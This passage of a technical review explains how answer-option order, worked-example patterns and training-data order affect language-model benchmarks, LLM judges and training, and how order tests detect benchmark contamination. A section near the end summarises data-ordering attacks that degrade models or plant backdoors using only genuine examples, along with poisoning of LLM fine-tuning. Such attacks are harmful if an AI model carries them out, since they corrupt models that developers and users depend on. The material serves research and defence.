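| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.4% | 26.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 40.3% | 30.4% |

Seven of the thirteen models scored between 27% and 31%, close to chance. But gpt-oss-20b was right more than twice as often as chance, so the new format hides the pattern from some models better than from others. Asking for full answers helped more than removing the letters did, and doing both worked best.

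On real benchmarks, a fall in accuracy could mean either that the format makes questions harder or that it removes an unfair gain. Nowak and colleagues' results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, help to separate the two. They moved the correct option in the test questions twice, once with the examples moved to match and once with the examples left alone. Averaging their figures over all thirteen models gives:

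| Format | Examples moved to match | Examples left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 79.3% | 73.9% |
| Dashes and full answers | 74.7% | 74.3% |

Matching examples raised accuracy by 5.3 points with letter answers, but by only 0.4 with full answers. Without matching examples, switching to full answers did not lower average accuracy. gpt-oss-20b scored 82.7% with letters and matching examples, and 72.3% with full answers. Most of that drop came from losing the benefit of the pattern, because the model scored only 73.7% with letters and unmoved examples.

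The format does lower some models' accuracy. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, gpt-oss-20b fell from 45.6% to 36.7% even though the researchers left the examples unaltered in both formats. Across five real benchmarks, the format reduced the variance between option orders to about a third of its original level on average, but it made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. The format was not designed to remove a model's own position bias.

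### Whether using the pattern is a mistake

When all five worked examples have the answer C, it is reasonable for a model to infer that the next answer is also C, and in the nonsense test that inference was correct. The high scores are a problem for anyone trying to measure knowledge, but the flaw is in the prompt.

On a real question, a sound reasoner would weigh the pattern against what it knows. Suppose a model works through a problem and assigns a probability of 90% to B and 3.3% to each other option. Taken alone, the five examples from the start of this section make C 79% likely and each other letter 7% likely. Multiplying the two probabilities for each option and rescaling gives 67% for B and 28% for C, so the model should still answer B. If it had assigned only 40% to B and 20% to each other option, it should have switched to C.

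The pattern is useful evidence only if whoever arranged the test question knew the answer and followed the same habit. This is plausible in a benchmark. But someone who asks a model for help usually doesn't know which option is correct, so they can't have put it at C on purpose. A model that applies the pattern to such questions is making a mistake, even if every example followed it.

Models also follow patterns even when clear evidence contradicts them. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested models on screenshots in which one of several repeated elements differed from the rest. In many cases, models such as Claude Opus 4.6 described the difference and estimated the correct value in their reasoning, but then answered with the value that fitted the pattern.

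*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that training two small models to ignore cues made them less likely to follow helpful cues as well as harmful ones. The effect weakened when the cue came after the options instead of before them.

Prompt authors can more easily remove the pattern by placing the correct option in each example at random. Even then, in about 41% of prompts with five examples, the same letter will be correct in at least three. Such an imbalance can affect accuracy. When about three quarters of the answers in Yan and colleagues' examples were D, accuracy on questions with the answer D was 66.9%, compared with 59.5% for balanced examples. If a benchmark reuses the same five examples for every question, an accidental imbalance will favour the same letter throughout the test. Drawing new examples and positions for each question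 prevents this.

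## Multiple-choice benchmarks and pairwise judging after the options are shuffled

Placing correct options at random, in worked examples or in the test itself, guarantees that a policy that looks only at position scores 1/*k* on average with *k* options. But the order can still sway a model that reads the options, causing it to miss questions it knows enough to answer correctly.

### One question in four orders

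Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off. They rotated the options so that each one appeared once at every letter:

| A | B | C | D | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | light | solar | electrical | highest | highest (heat is A) |
| electrical | heat | light | solar | 56% | 44% |
| solar | electrical | heat | light | 56% | 44% |
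| light | solar | electrical | heat | 68% | 32% |

The model answered A in all four orders, so it was right once, which is what random guessing would score on average. Whenever the correct answer, "heat", was not at A, it was still a strong second choice, and the other two options got almost no probability. The model could therefore partly identify the correct answer, but its bias toward A was just strong enough to override this.

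### Large swings in 2023, smaller ones now

In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported that scores differed by 13 to 75 percentage points between the most and least favorable option orders, depending on the model and benchmark. In 2024, Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes to a benchmark, such as reordering the options, could move models by up to eight places in a ranking.

More recent models vary widely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran MMLU four times, with every correct option at A, then B, C and D. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in percentage points, with the models' long "thinking" modes switched off:

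| Model | Letter only | Letter only, after five examples | Short written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models generally did better, but Qwen3-235B had a bigger gap than the much smaller Qwen3-32B when both answered with only a letter. Written reasoning helped more consistently than size did. The 56.9-point gap probably comes partly from the worked examples, whose answers may have been unevenly spread over the letters.

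The gaps were often larger outside English, even when the models wrote out their reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.9 in English to 29.5 in Arabic. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias, based on two models, both from DeepSeek.

Results from a law school admission test suggest that strong models' multiple-choice scores don't depend much on the order of the options. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions with the options in their original order and again with them shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on the original order and 98.7% after shuffling, and only five of its answers changed between right and wrong. The accuracy of two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also barely changed, but 25% and 30% of their answers switched between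 right and wrong.

Ku concludes that the small models responded randomly, not by position, because they gained about as many correct answers as they lost. This is weak evidence, because a model that always chose A would also gain about as many as it lost if one evenly spread answer key replaced another. The better evidence is that the models chose the letters about equally often, and that when Ku asked the same question five times, the small models gave five identical answers on only 35% and 45% of questions. Much of the change probably had nothing to do with the shuffle.

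Moving every correct option to the same letter is a more sensitive test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluation is All You Need*, using the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and several models, including one of Ku's two small models. Most changes to the order or the correct letter shifted scores by more than 5 points, while repeating an identical run shifted them by at most 0.7. Scores were highest when the correct option was at A, where some open-source harnesses put it by default. A developer who uses such a harness may therefore report a higher score than one who shuffles the options.

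### How an order effect can stay hidden

High accuracy leaves little room for an order effect to show. If a model's answer to a question changes between rotations, at least one of its *k* answers must be wrong. Ok and colleagues derive a limit from this:

flip rate ≤ *k* × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy here is the average over all rotations. A model with 98% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 8% of them, however biased it is. At 75% accuracy or below, it could in principle flip on every question.

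Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four commercial models on five MMLU subjects with the options in every possible order. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Frontier models score above that range on MMLU, so Tamba argues that finding no bias there shows only that the benchmark can't measure it. The same models could still be sensitive to option order on a harder test.

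Order effects can also cancel out across questions, so that a model's answers change with the order of the options but its accuracy is about the same wherever the correct option is placed. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer between rotations of the options on 22.5% of MMLU questions, though the standard deviation of its accuracy across the correct option's letters was only 0.4 points. Reasoning before answering made Llama 3.1 8B favor particular letters less, cutting the standard deviation from 5.6 points to 0.8, but its answer still changed on 53% of questions, compared with 55% when it answered directly.

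Ok and colleagues turn this distinction into an exact formula. Over a full set of rotations, a stable answer lands once on every letter, so only flipping questions can make the letter counts uneven:

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of answers on flipping questions

Both kinds of unevenness are the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A model that flips on 40% of questions with an unevenness of 0.05 has the same total, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with an unevenness of 0.20, so letter counts alone don't distinguish the two models.

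Some flips have nothing to do with order, because many commercial models can answer the same prompt differently. Ok and colleagues measured this by repeating one order and comparing the disagreement with that between two different orders. They asked for one-letter replies to 535 MMLU questions:

| Model | Same order twice | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
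| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the options moved than in the repeated run. Without that run for comparison, all three models would have seemed sensitive to order.

### Letters, slots and close candidates

Two papers from October 2026 examine what makes "System One models" change their answers. This is their term for models that choose an option in a single pass without writing any reasoning. Companies use such models for tasks where speed matters, such as routing customer messages or picking a tool for an agent.

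When a designer shuffles options, each one gets a new letter and a new slot in the list. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, separated the two by moving only the letters or only the texts. They also fine-tuned the models on 9,100 questions with a fresh random order for each example. The table gives the share of answers that changed:

| What moved | Gemma 4 12B, before → after training | Qwen3-8B, before → after training |
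|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 9.1% → 5.4% | 14.0% → 3.8% |
| Slots only | 12.0% → 8.4% | 22.7% → 6.8% |
| Both (an ordinary shuffle) | 11.9% → 5.6% | 20.0% → 6.0% |

Moving the slots had more effect than moving the letters, so removing the letters from a test would not eliminate the dependence on order. But in both conditions that separated letters from slots, the letters no longer ran from A downward. This unusual layout may itself have changed some answers, especially in models trained on ordinary lists.

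Training on shuffled orders lowered the flip rate to about 6% after three passes through the data. Some flips probably remain because shuffling removes the reward for favoring a position but doesn't require the model to give the same answer in every order. The training only rewards the correct answer in the order shown. When two options seem almost equally good, a slight remaining preference for a position can still decide between them.

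In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) found that order mostly affects close decisions. They asked models about each option separately to get a ranking that order couldn't influence. When reordering the options on 20-option questions changed a model's answer, the old answer, the new one or both ranked in the top three over 90% of the time. Qwen3-8B changed its answer on more than a third of questions where its most likely answer had a probability below 80%, but on only 7% where that probability was at least 99.9%.

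Changing the order of the options can bring back one the model had apparently ruled out. Qwen3-8B sorted banking questions into 20 categories, and when its answer changed with the order, both answers were candidates in only 43% of cases. In another 47%, one answer came from outside the top three.

More options also create more uncertainty. On the banking questions, Qwen3-8B's flip rate rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with 20.

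These results apply most directly to models that answer without reasoning first, including some current commercial ones. Huang and colleagues found that shuffling the options once changed an average of 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers across five benchmarks. They report that Luna gave identical answers to identical requests, which it did not do in the test by Ok and colleagues, so the two groups probably used different settings. It would be a mistake to apply the 6% plateau to frontier reasoning models, because it comes from only two models of moderate size, and a model that reasons first can compare the options in its own words before choosing.

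### Why order affects a model's reading of the options

Most language models use causal attention, so each token can draw only on tokens before it. The model processes option A without access to B, C or D, but processes D with access to the other three. Moving an option's text from A to D therefore changes the context the model can use when processing that text.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, changed the position of the passage instead of the order of the options. Models scored over 14 percentage points higher when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after them. If the passage comes last, the model has already processed the options without it.

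*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* traces position bias to both causal attention and position embeddings, which encode each token's position. The decision model in *Maya a1* doesn't generate its answer token by token, but its choices also depended on the order of the options. After fine-tuning on shuffled options, its flip rate was still 7.2%. Fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the rate to 0.5% when the options had the same position embeddings and couldn't attend to one another.

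Teng and colleagues' Prism-1 applies this idea to ordinary language models. It starts every option at the same position after the question and processes each one without access to the others, so shuffling them can't change the answer. Its accuracy was within one point of that of a conventional model trained on the same data. The drawback is that the model can't compare options directly, which some questions require.

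### Correct answers without the question

Shuffling the options also can't stop a model from recognizing them. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) removed the questions from six benchmarks and gave 17 open models only the options. On MMLU, almost all the models kept more than half their original accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% without the questions and 89.2% with them.

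The position of the options explained very little of the models' accuracy without the questions. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the options on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, average accuracy went from 38.4% to 38.2%. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions had a much larger effect, lowering Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%.

The researchers suspected contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in training data. To test whether it could produce the effect, they trained Llama 2 7B on 15 MMLU subjects and compared its scores without the questions on those subjects and on 15 others:

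| Subjects | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 30.8% | 63.1% |
| Not included | 27.7% | 36.5% |

The gain was much larger on the subjects in the training data, so the model had apparently memorized sets of options with their answers, which shuffling doesn't disrupt. The gain of nearly nine points on the other subjects suggests that the model also learned more general clues about which options tend to be correct.

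The experiment shows that contamination alone can produce high scores without questions, but not how much of the original models' scores came from it. Replacing the wrong options breaks up a memorized set, but it also removes legitimate clues, such as a shared theme that lets a model guess the question. The study left out chat models because they may refuse to answer without a question.

### What the remedies cost

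**One fixed shuffle** needs no extra model runs and is often good enough for a total score. Suppose order decides a model's answer on 20% of questions, and the model gets half of those right on average. The choice of shuffle typically moves its score by about 0.7 points on a test of 1,000 questions and 2.2 points on a test of 100. But if a benchmark reuses the shuffle, this error stays the same in every run, so repeating the test won't reveal it.

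Shuffling the options afresh for each run takes no more compute than reusing one shuffle, and it makes the error from option order visible as variation between runs. Averaging four runs halves that error. Two models' scores are easier to compare if both models get the same new order in each run.

Scoring every rotation of the answer options stops a model's preference for certain letters from favoring one answer key over another, but the number of test items grows with the number of options. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a benchmark of gene knowledge, turned 2,710 questions into 9,010 test items per model this way.

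Combining the results from the rotations can also produce a single, more stable answer, but the method matters. On the radiator question, the model chose a different option in each order, so a vote would be a four-way tie, while averaging the probabilities would clearly favor "heat".

An average over rotations of the options still depends somewhat on the starting order. Four options have 24 orders, which form six cycles of four, and a shuffle can move a question from one cycle to another. Across five benchmarks and two open models, Huang and colleagues found that a shuffle changed 18.6% of single-pass answers and 9.3% of averaged ones. Their alternative, Runoff, scores every option alone and then compares only the leading candidates in rotation, so the original order has no effect. With 20 options and three candidates, the model reads 20 + 3² = 29 options instead of 20² = 400. On questions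 that need reasoning, Runoff was a few points less accurate than averaging because it sometimes eliminated the correct option too early.

**Estimating and removing the bias** takes fewer queries than running every question with its options in every rotation. A method called PriDe runs only a small sample of questions that way to estimate how much the model favors each letter. On the remaining questions, it divides each option's probability by the estimate for its letter. With a 5% sample of four-option questions, this takes about 15% more queries than running each question once.

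Suppose the estimate for Phi-3-mini were 40% for A and 20% for each other letter. In the second order of the radiator question, A would get 56/40 = 1.4 and "heat" would get 44/20 = 2.2, so the correction would fix the answer. In the fourth order, A would get 68/40 = 1.7 and "heat" would get 32/20 = 1.6, so the model would still be wrong and its answer would still change with the order.

Ok and colleagues found the same pattern across many open models. They compared PriDe with a method that asks each question in an order and its reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option:

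| Remedy | Accuracy gap between letters | Model pairs whose ranking depends on order | Change in accuracy | Change in consistently wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

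PriDe made the flipping answers less uneven but barely changed the flip rate. Reversal eliminated about a third of the flips, although many of those questions then got a consistently wrong answer. It also doubles the number of queries. Because A swaps places with D and B with C, reversal cancels a steady preference for earlier letters but not a preference for A and D over B and C.

**Answering without letters** has mixed results. The format from Nowak and colleagues lists the options with dashes and asks for the full answer, so the model still sees all the options. Hanna and Feng instead asked models to answer before seeing the options, then had a language model match each answer to an option. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, this reduced flips by 7.6 points without a significant change in accuracy. For Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered accuracy by 5.8 points and didn't reduce flips. When a fixed program matched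 the answers to options by meaning, there were no flips, but accuracy fell sharply.

They also had models score each option separately from 0 to 100. Order can't affect these scores, but on 5% to 21% of MMLU questions, whether the answer was correct depended on a tie. The method also fails on options such as "all of the above", which a model can't judge without seeing the others.

### Judges that compare two texts

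Developers often ask a language model which of two texts is better, for example to rank other models or to produce training data. The question has two long options, and the answer is usually a matter of opinion, so close decisions are common.

LechMazur (2026) released a benchmark in April that gives model judges two lightly edited versions of the same story, then swaps their order. The median model reversed its choice in 45% of the pairs with decisive verdicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. On average, models picked the version shown first 63% of the time.

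A judge choosing at random would reverse its choice in 50% of pairs, and the median model was only slightly more consistent. GPT-5.4 reversed its choice in 66% of pairs, more often than chance, which is strong evidence of a position bias. However, the two versions were deliberately similar, and judges should reverse themselves less often when one text is clearly better.

A judge's preference can also change at random, without any swap. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated identical comparisons 50 times with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini and found that preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, separately measure whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether the verdict stays the same after a swap, and whether the reversals favor the first or second text.

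Randomizing the order of two models' answers keeps position from favoring either model on average. If the answers are equally good and a judge picks the first one 63% of the time, a model that always comes first wins 63% of comparisons, while one that comes first half the time wins 50%. Individual verdicts still depend on order just as much, which matters if a developer uses them as training data.

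Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results takes twice as many judgments, but it cancels any preference for a position that is equally strong in both orders. Suppose a judge gives a text an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 55%, a slight preference for that text. If the judge reports only a winner, the two verdicts conflict and the developer has to record a tie. If verdicts reversed in 45% of pairs, nearly half of the comparisons would become ties. Agreement in both orders doesn't prove that a judgment is sound, since a judge choosing at random would pick the same text twice half the time.

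A stronger judge helps, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges still had some position bias. It also found that polling a judge repeatedly added little when its errors were correlated. Collecting more votes with the texts in the same order reduces random variation but not the judge's bias toward the first text.

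## Training data presented in a fixed or repeated order

Training examples can be shuffled, like the options within a question. Developers normally do this because training on the same examples in a different order produces different weights.

### Why the sequence affects the weights

Most training uses some form of stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, calculates how to change the weights to reduce the model's *loss* (its prediction error) on that batch, adjusts them slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next batch. One pass through all the data is an *epoch*.

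Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 4. Example X pulls it towards 0, example Y pulls it towards 10, and each update covers half the remaining distance. If X comes first, the weight goes from 4 to 2 to 6. If Y comes first, it goes from 4 to 7 to 3.5. When each update covers only a tenth of the distance, the final weights are 4.24 and 4.14, so the order makes much less difference.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general version. With a step size of η, the weights after one epoch are

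old weights − η × (sum of the batch gradients) + η² × (a term that depends on the order) + smaller terms

The sum is the same in any order, and the next term, which does depend on the order, shrinks with the square of the step size. In the example, making the steps one fifth as large reduced the gap between the two orders from 2.5 to 0.1, a factor of 25.

On average, an update from a randomly drawn batch moves a model in the same direction as an update from the whole dataset would. A long run of similar examples pushes the model in a different direction and can undo what it learned from earlier ones, an effect researchers call catastrophic interference. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared fine-tuning on ordered and shuffled data in six settings. In all six, models trained on shuffled data finished with less unrecovered loss, a measure of what a model has learned and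 then forgotten.

### Recovery before a document returns

A developer who shuffles the training data once and reuses that order in every epoch creates a repeating cycle. *Reawakening knowledge* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which this trained models about as quickly as reshuffling did, but also finds that large networks adapt to the cycle.

They fine-tuned Pythia language models on news articles from a dataset that was not in the models' original training data. In the main experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 articles, going through them five times in the same order and making ten updates on each article before moving to the next. They measured the model's loss on every article throughout.

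In the first epoch, the model gradually forgot article 1 as it trained on the others. In the second, its loss on article 1 rose until about article 60, then started to fall before article 1 came back. By the time article 1 returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The same happened with the other articles. When the researchers reshuffled the articles in each epoch, the loss on an article kept rising until that article returned.

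Yang and colleagues call this *anticipatory recovery* and measure it with a recovery score:

(peak loss − loss just before the article returns) / (peak loss − loss just after the previous training on it)

If the loss on an article is 1.0 after training on it, peaks at 3.0, and falls to 1.8 just before the article returns, the loss has fallen by 1.2 after rising by 2.0, so the score is 1.2/2.0, or 60%.

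The effect depends on model size. It was much stronger in models with 410 million parameters than in those with 160 million, and models trained from scratch needed at least eight layers and a width of 512 to show it clearly. It was also stronger when the model fitted each article well before moving on, for example because it made more updates on each one or the articles were shorter. It persisted with 200 articles, and was weaker but still present when the researchers randomly hid some words. Some image classifiers showed it too.

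The table gives the average loss on each article just before the model trained on it again, over the second to fifth epochs:

| Parameters | Same order every epoch | New order every epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

The fixed order reduced this loss by 19% to 32%, even though the average wait between visits to an article was the same. The researchers tested the models only on the articles they had trained on, so this doesn't mean that the models became better at predicting text in general. Measuring forgetting with a fixed cycle would also underestimate how much the model forgets when the order changes.

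The model never had two articles in its context at once, so it couldn't learn from the text which one came next. Yang and colleagues propose that neighbouring articles develop similar representations in the network. They illustrate this with a toy model with a fast part, which jumps to fit the current task, and a slow part, which stores a position for each task. When task 8 follows task 7, the fast part is still at task 7's position, and the slow part pulls task 8's position towards it. Over several epochs, neighbouring tasks end up side by side. Because the first task follows the last, the positions form a circle, and the fast part approaches task 1 before task 1 returns.

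Two observations support this. The last-layer weights of the 1-billion-parameter model, when reduced to three dimensions, traced a spiral with one turn per epoch. Training on an article also helped the model on the article before it nearly as much as on the one after it, which suggests that neighbouring articles had become similar for the model, not that it was predicting the next article. The toy model doesn't explain why the effect is strongest in language models.

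Nothing in the training rewarded this use of the order. Each update reduces the loss on the current article, and the algorithm never compares weights by their loss on the next article. In always-A training, by contrast, choosing A earned the reward directly. Anticipatory recovery is therefore a side effect of learning the content rather than a shortcut in the sense of a policy that earns reward, but it shows that a network can pick up a regularity in the order of its data.

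### Traces of the training order inside a model

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model retains information about when it learned something. They gave 16,000 famous people random aliases, divided them into six groups, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions and answers about one group after another. They then asked the model about each alias and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

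The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A *probe*, here a simple classifier that reads the activations, could distinguish first-group aliases from sixth-group aliases with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers tested the probe on aliases it hadn't been trained on, so it couldn't have memorized which alias belonged to which group. The probe was less accurate at distinguishing neighbouring groups.

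A group's position on the line mostly reflects how recently the model trained on it. Training the model on an earlier group again moved that group to the most recent end, and extra training on a group also moved it in that direction. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence didn't fully explain the probe's success.

Shuffling the data afterwards did not erase the information. After 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together, the probe could still distinguish the first group from the sixth with about 63% accuracy. When the researchers mixed the groups from the start, accuracy was 50%.

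A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it could, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had learned two groups in sequence and fine-tuned it to answer which stage an alias came from, A or B. It was right for 79.8% of new aliases, compared with 50% for guessing. The model can therefore use the information, at least after training that rewards doing so. The researchers don't claim that models do this in ordinary use.

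A model would benefit from information about when it learned something only if that timing predicted the right answer. For example, if a developer's later data always corrected mistakes in earlier data, trusting the more recent of two conflicting facts would make the model more accurate. The evidence that models retain this information is also much weaker for individual examples. When both training stages covered the same people but used different questions, a probe correctly identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

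Language models retain a trace of the order of their training data even when that order is random, because they memorize later examples slightly better than earlier ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this effect to test whether one model was derived from another. They took over 40 models fine-tuned from known base models and checked whether each assigned higher probability to its base model's later training examples. For all but six, the correlation was so strong that an unrelated model would match it by chance at most about once in 100 million tries. This calculation is valid because shuffling the training data makes its order independent of its content.

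### Detecting a benchmark by its published order

The same kind of memory can reveal contamination. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) use the fact that the order of a benchmark's questions is usually arbitrary. A model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other order, but one that has memorized the file will assign question 18 a higher probability when it comes right after question 17.

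Their basic method is a permutation test:

1. Calculate the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order.
2. Shuffle the questions many times and calculate the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count how many shuffled versions are more likely than the published one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one.

If none of 99 shuffles is more likely under the model than the original order, the p-value is 1/100. A model that had never seen the file would produce a result this extreme only 1% of the time.

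Obtaining a very small p-value requires a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. It divides the file into pieces, compares the score of each piece in its published order with the average score of its shuffled versions, and uses a standard statistical test to check whether the published order tends to score higher.

The researchers tested the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. It detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data and none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, it detected some sets that appeared twice, and the detection threshold was around four copies.

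They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of school science questions. Across about 30 tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

The method can falsely indicate contamination if the published order contains a pattern, such as questions grouped by topic. Oren and colleagues suspected such a pattern in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files, and they urge benchmark designers to shuffle their questions before release and to state that they did. The method can also miss contamination, for example if a model trained on the questions separately or in another order.

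### How the order test has fared since

*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual evaluation, used the test on open models with about 7 billion parameters and found signs of contamination in all of them except the base version of Gemma. A natural pattern in the files would probably have affected both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, so exposure during the later training is a plausible explanation for the difference.

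In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) checked for false alarms more directly by comparing five current models with BLIP-2, an older model that was unlikely to have seen medical benchmarks. LLaVA-OneVision seemed to recognize the order of PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, but so did BLIP-2. PathVQA groups its questions by source slide, and both models' preference disappeared when the researchers arranged the questions differently. A result for Qwen2.5-VL on another benchmark, SLAKE, held up under these checks. All five current models also preferred the published order of a public copy of OmniMedVQA, but BLIP-2 did not.

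These comparisons are useful but not conclusive. A second older model, InstructBLIP, showed no preference for PathVQA's order, although that order contains a natural pattern. If the researchers had used only InstructBLIP, they might have mistaken the pattern for contamination. The OmniMedVQA result relies on BLIP-2 in the same way.

A negative result is harder to interpret. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used the order test with two other methods to find benchmarks that particular models had not seen. Combining methods is sensible, but all three could miss a benchmark that a model saw only once. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a probe designed to detect such exposure from a model's activations. It scored 54.0 for text seen once and 51.9 for text seen twice, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

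Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate what a test that scores items separately can detect. Its power depends on

(share of items seen) × (how differently the model treats seen items) × √(number of items tested)

If it takes at least 1,000 items to detect that a model has seen 20% of a benchmark, it takes at least 4,000 to detect that it has seen 10%. Shihab and colleagues recommend estimating a test's statistical power before running it, so that a negative result has a clear meaning. They cite a study of 25 models in which various contamination tests were right in only 201 of 335 cases (60%).

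### Choosing the order as an attack

If order affects the weights, someone who controls it can damage a model without changing any data. Shumailov and colleagues showed this with an attacker who could interfere with the software that delivers training examples. Every image and label was genuine. The table shows test accuracy for several ways of choosing the order:

| Dataset | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Examples rearranged across batches |
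|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News (news texts) | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

The last column understates the damage to the image classifiers because it shows the best version from each training run, which came from the first epoch, before the attack began. After it began, their accuracy was close to chance. In another experiment, a single manipulated epoch early in training still affected accuracy 90 epochs later.

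The detailed results also show that when the training program drew new batches every epoch, reordering whole batches changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Even then, an attack that rearranged individual examples reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35%.

An attacker who could also repeat or leave out examples was able to plant a *backdoor*, which makes a model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in an image. Shumailov and colleagues did this with ordinary images that changed the weights much as images with the pattern would. The most successful backdoor worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and 68% of the time without it. Backdoors planted by altering the training images directly worked almost every time. The attack's success depended heavily on the pattern, and a different one worked at most 34% of the time, compared with about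 10% for a model with no backdoor.

Later evidence of damage from order alone is weaker. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose which 100 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits came first, and accuracy after five epochs fell from 95.9% to 95.0%. They ran each condition only once, so some of this small difference may be due to chance.

For large language models, the closest evidence concerns harmful examples that an attacker adds to the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that these examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. Those placed at the beginning were mostly ineffective because later training on clean data removed their effect. Order therefore matters for language models too, but these attacks differ from one that uses only clean data.

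### Proving which order a developer used

The backdoor experiment points to a problem for auditors. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that if carefully chosen examples can imitate the effect of other examples, no one can use a model's weights to prove what data it trained on. A developer could train on one dataset and claim to have used another.

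Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose calculating the training order from the dataset. A hash function turns the data into a number that determines the shuffle. Changing a single character of the data produces an entirely different order, so a developer can't design examples for a particular moment in training. An auditor can recalculate the order and check it against saved versions of the model. A quick check shows only roughly when the model trained on each example, and a closer one requires repeating part of the training. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses publicly verifiable random numbers to choose the batches for the same purpose.

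Choi and colleagues note that their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody knows all the training data in advance. The model produces some of it during training, and it can also influence which tasks come next.

### Curricula that respond to the learner

An *adaptive curriculum* chooses tasks according to how well the learner is doing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method for choosing game levels is one example. Other curricula use the model's success rate. This rate matters in GRPO because a model learns only from groups of answers whose rewards differ. With eight answers per group, rewards differ in 99% of groups if the model solves the task half the time, but in only 34% if it solves the task 5% or 95% of the time. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty therefore wastes less compute.

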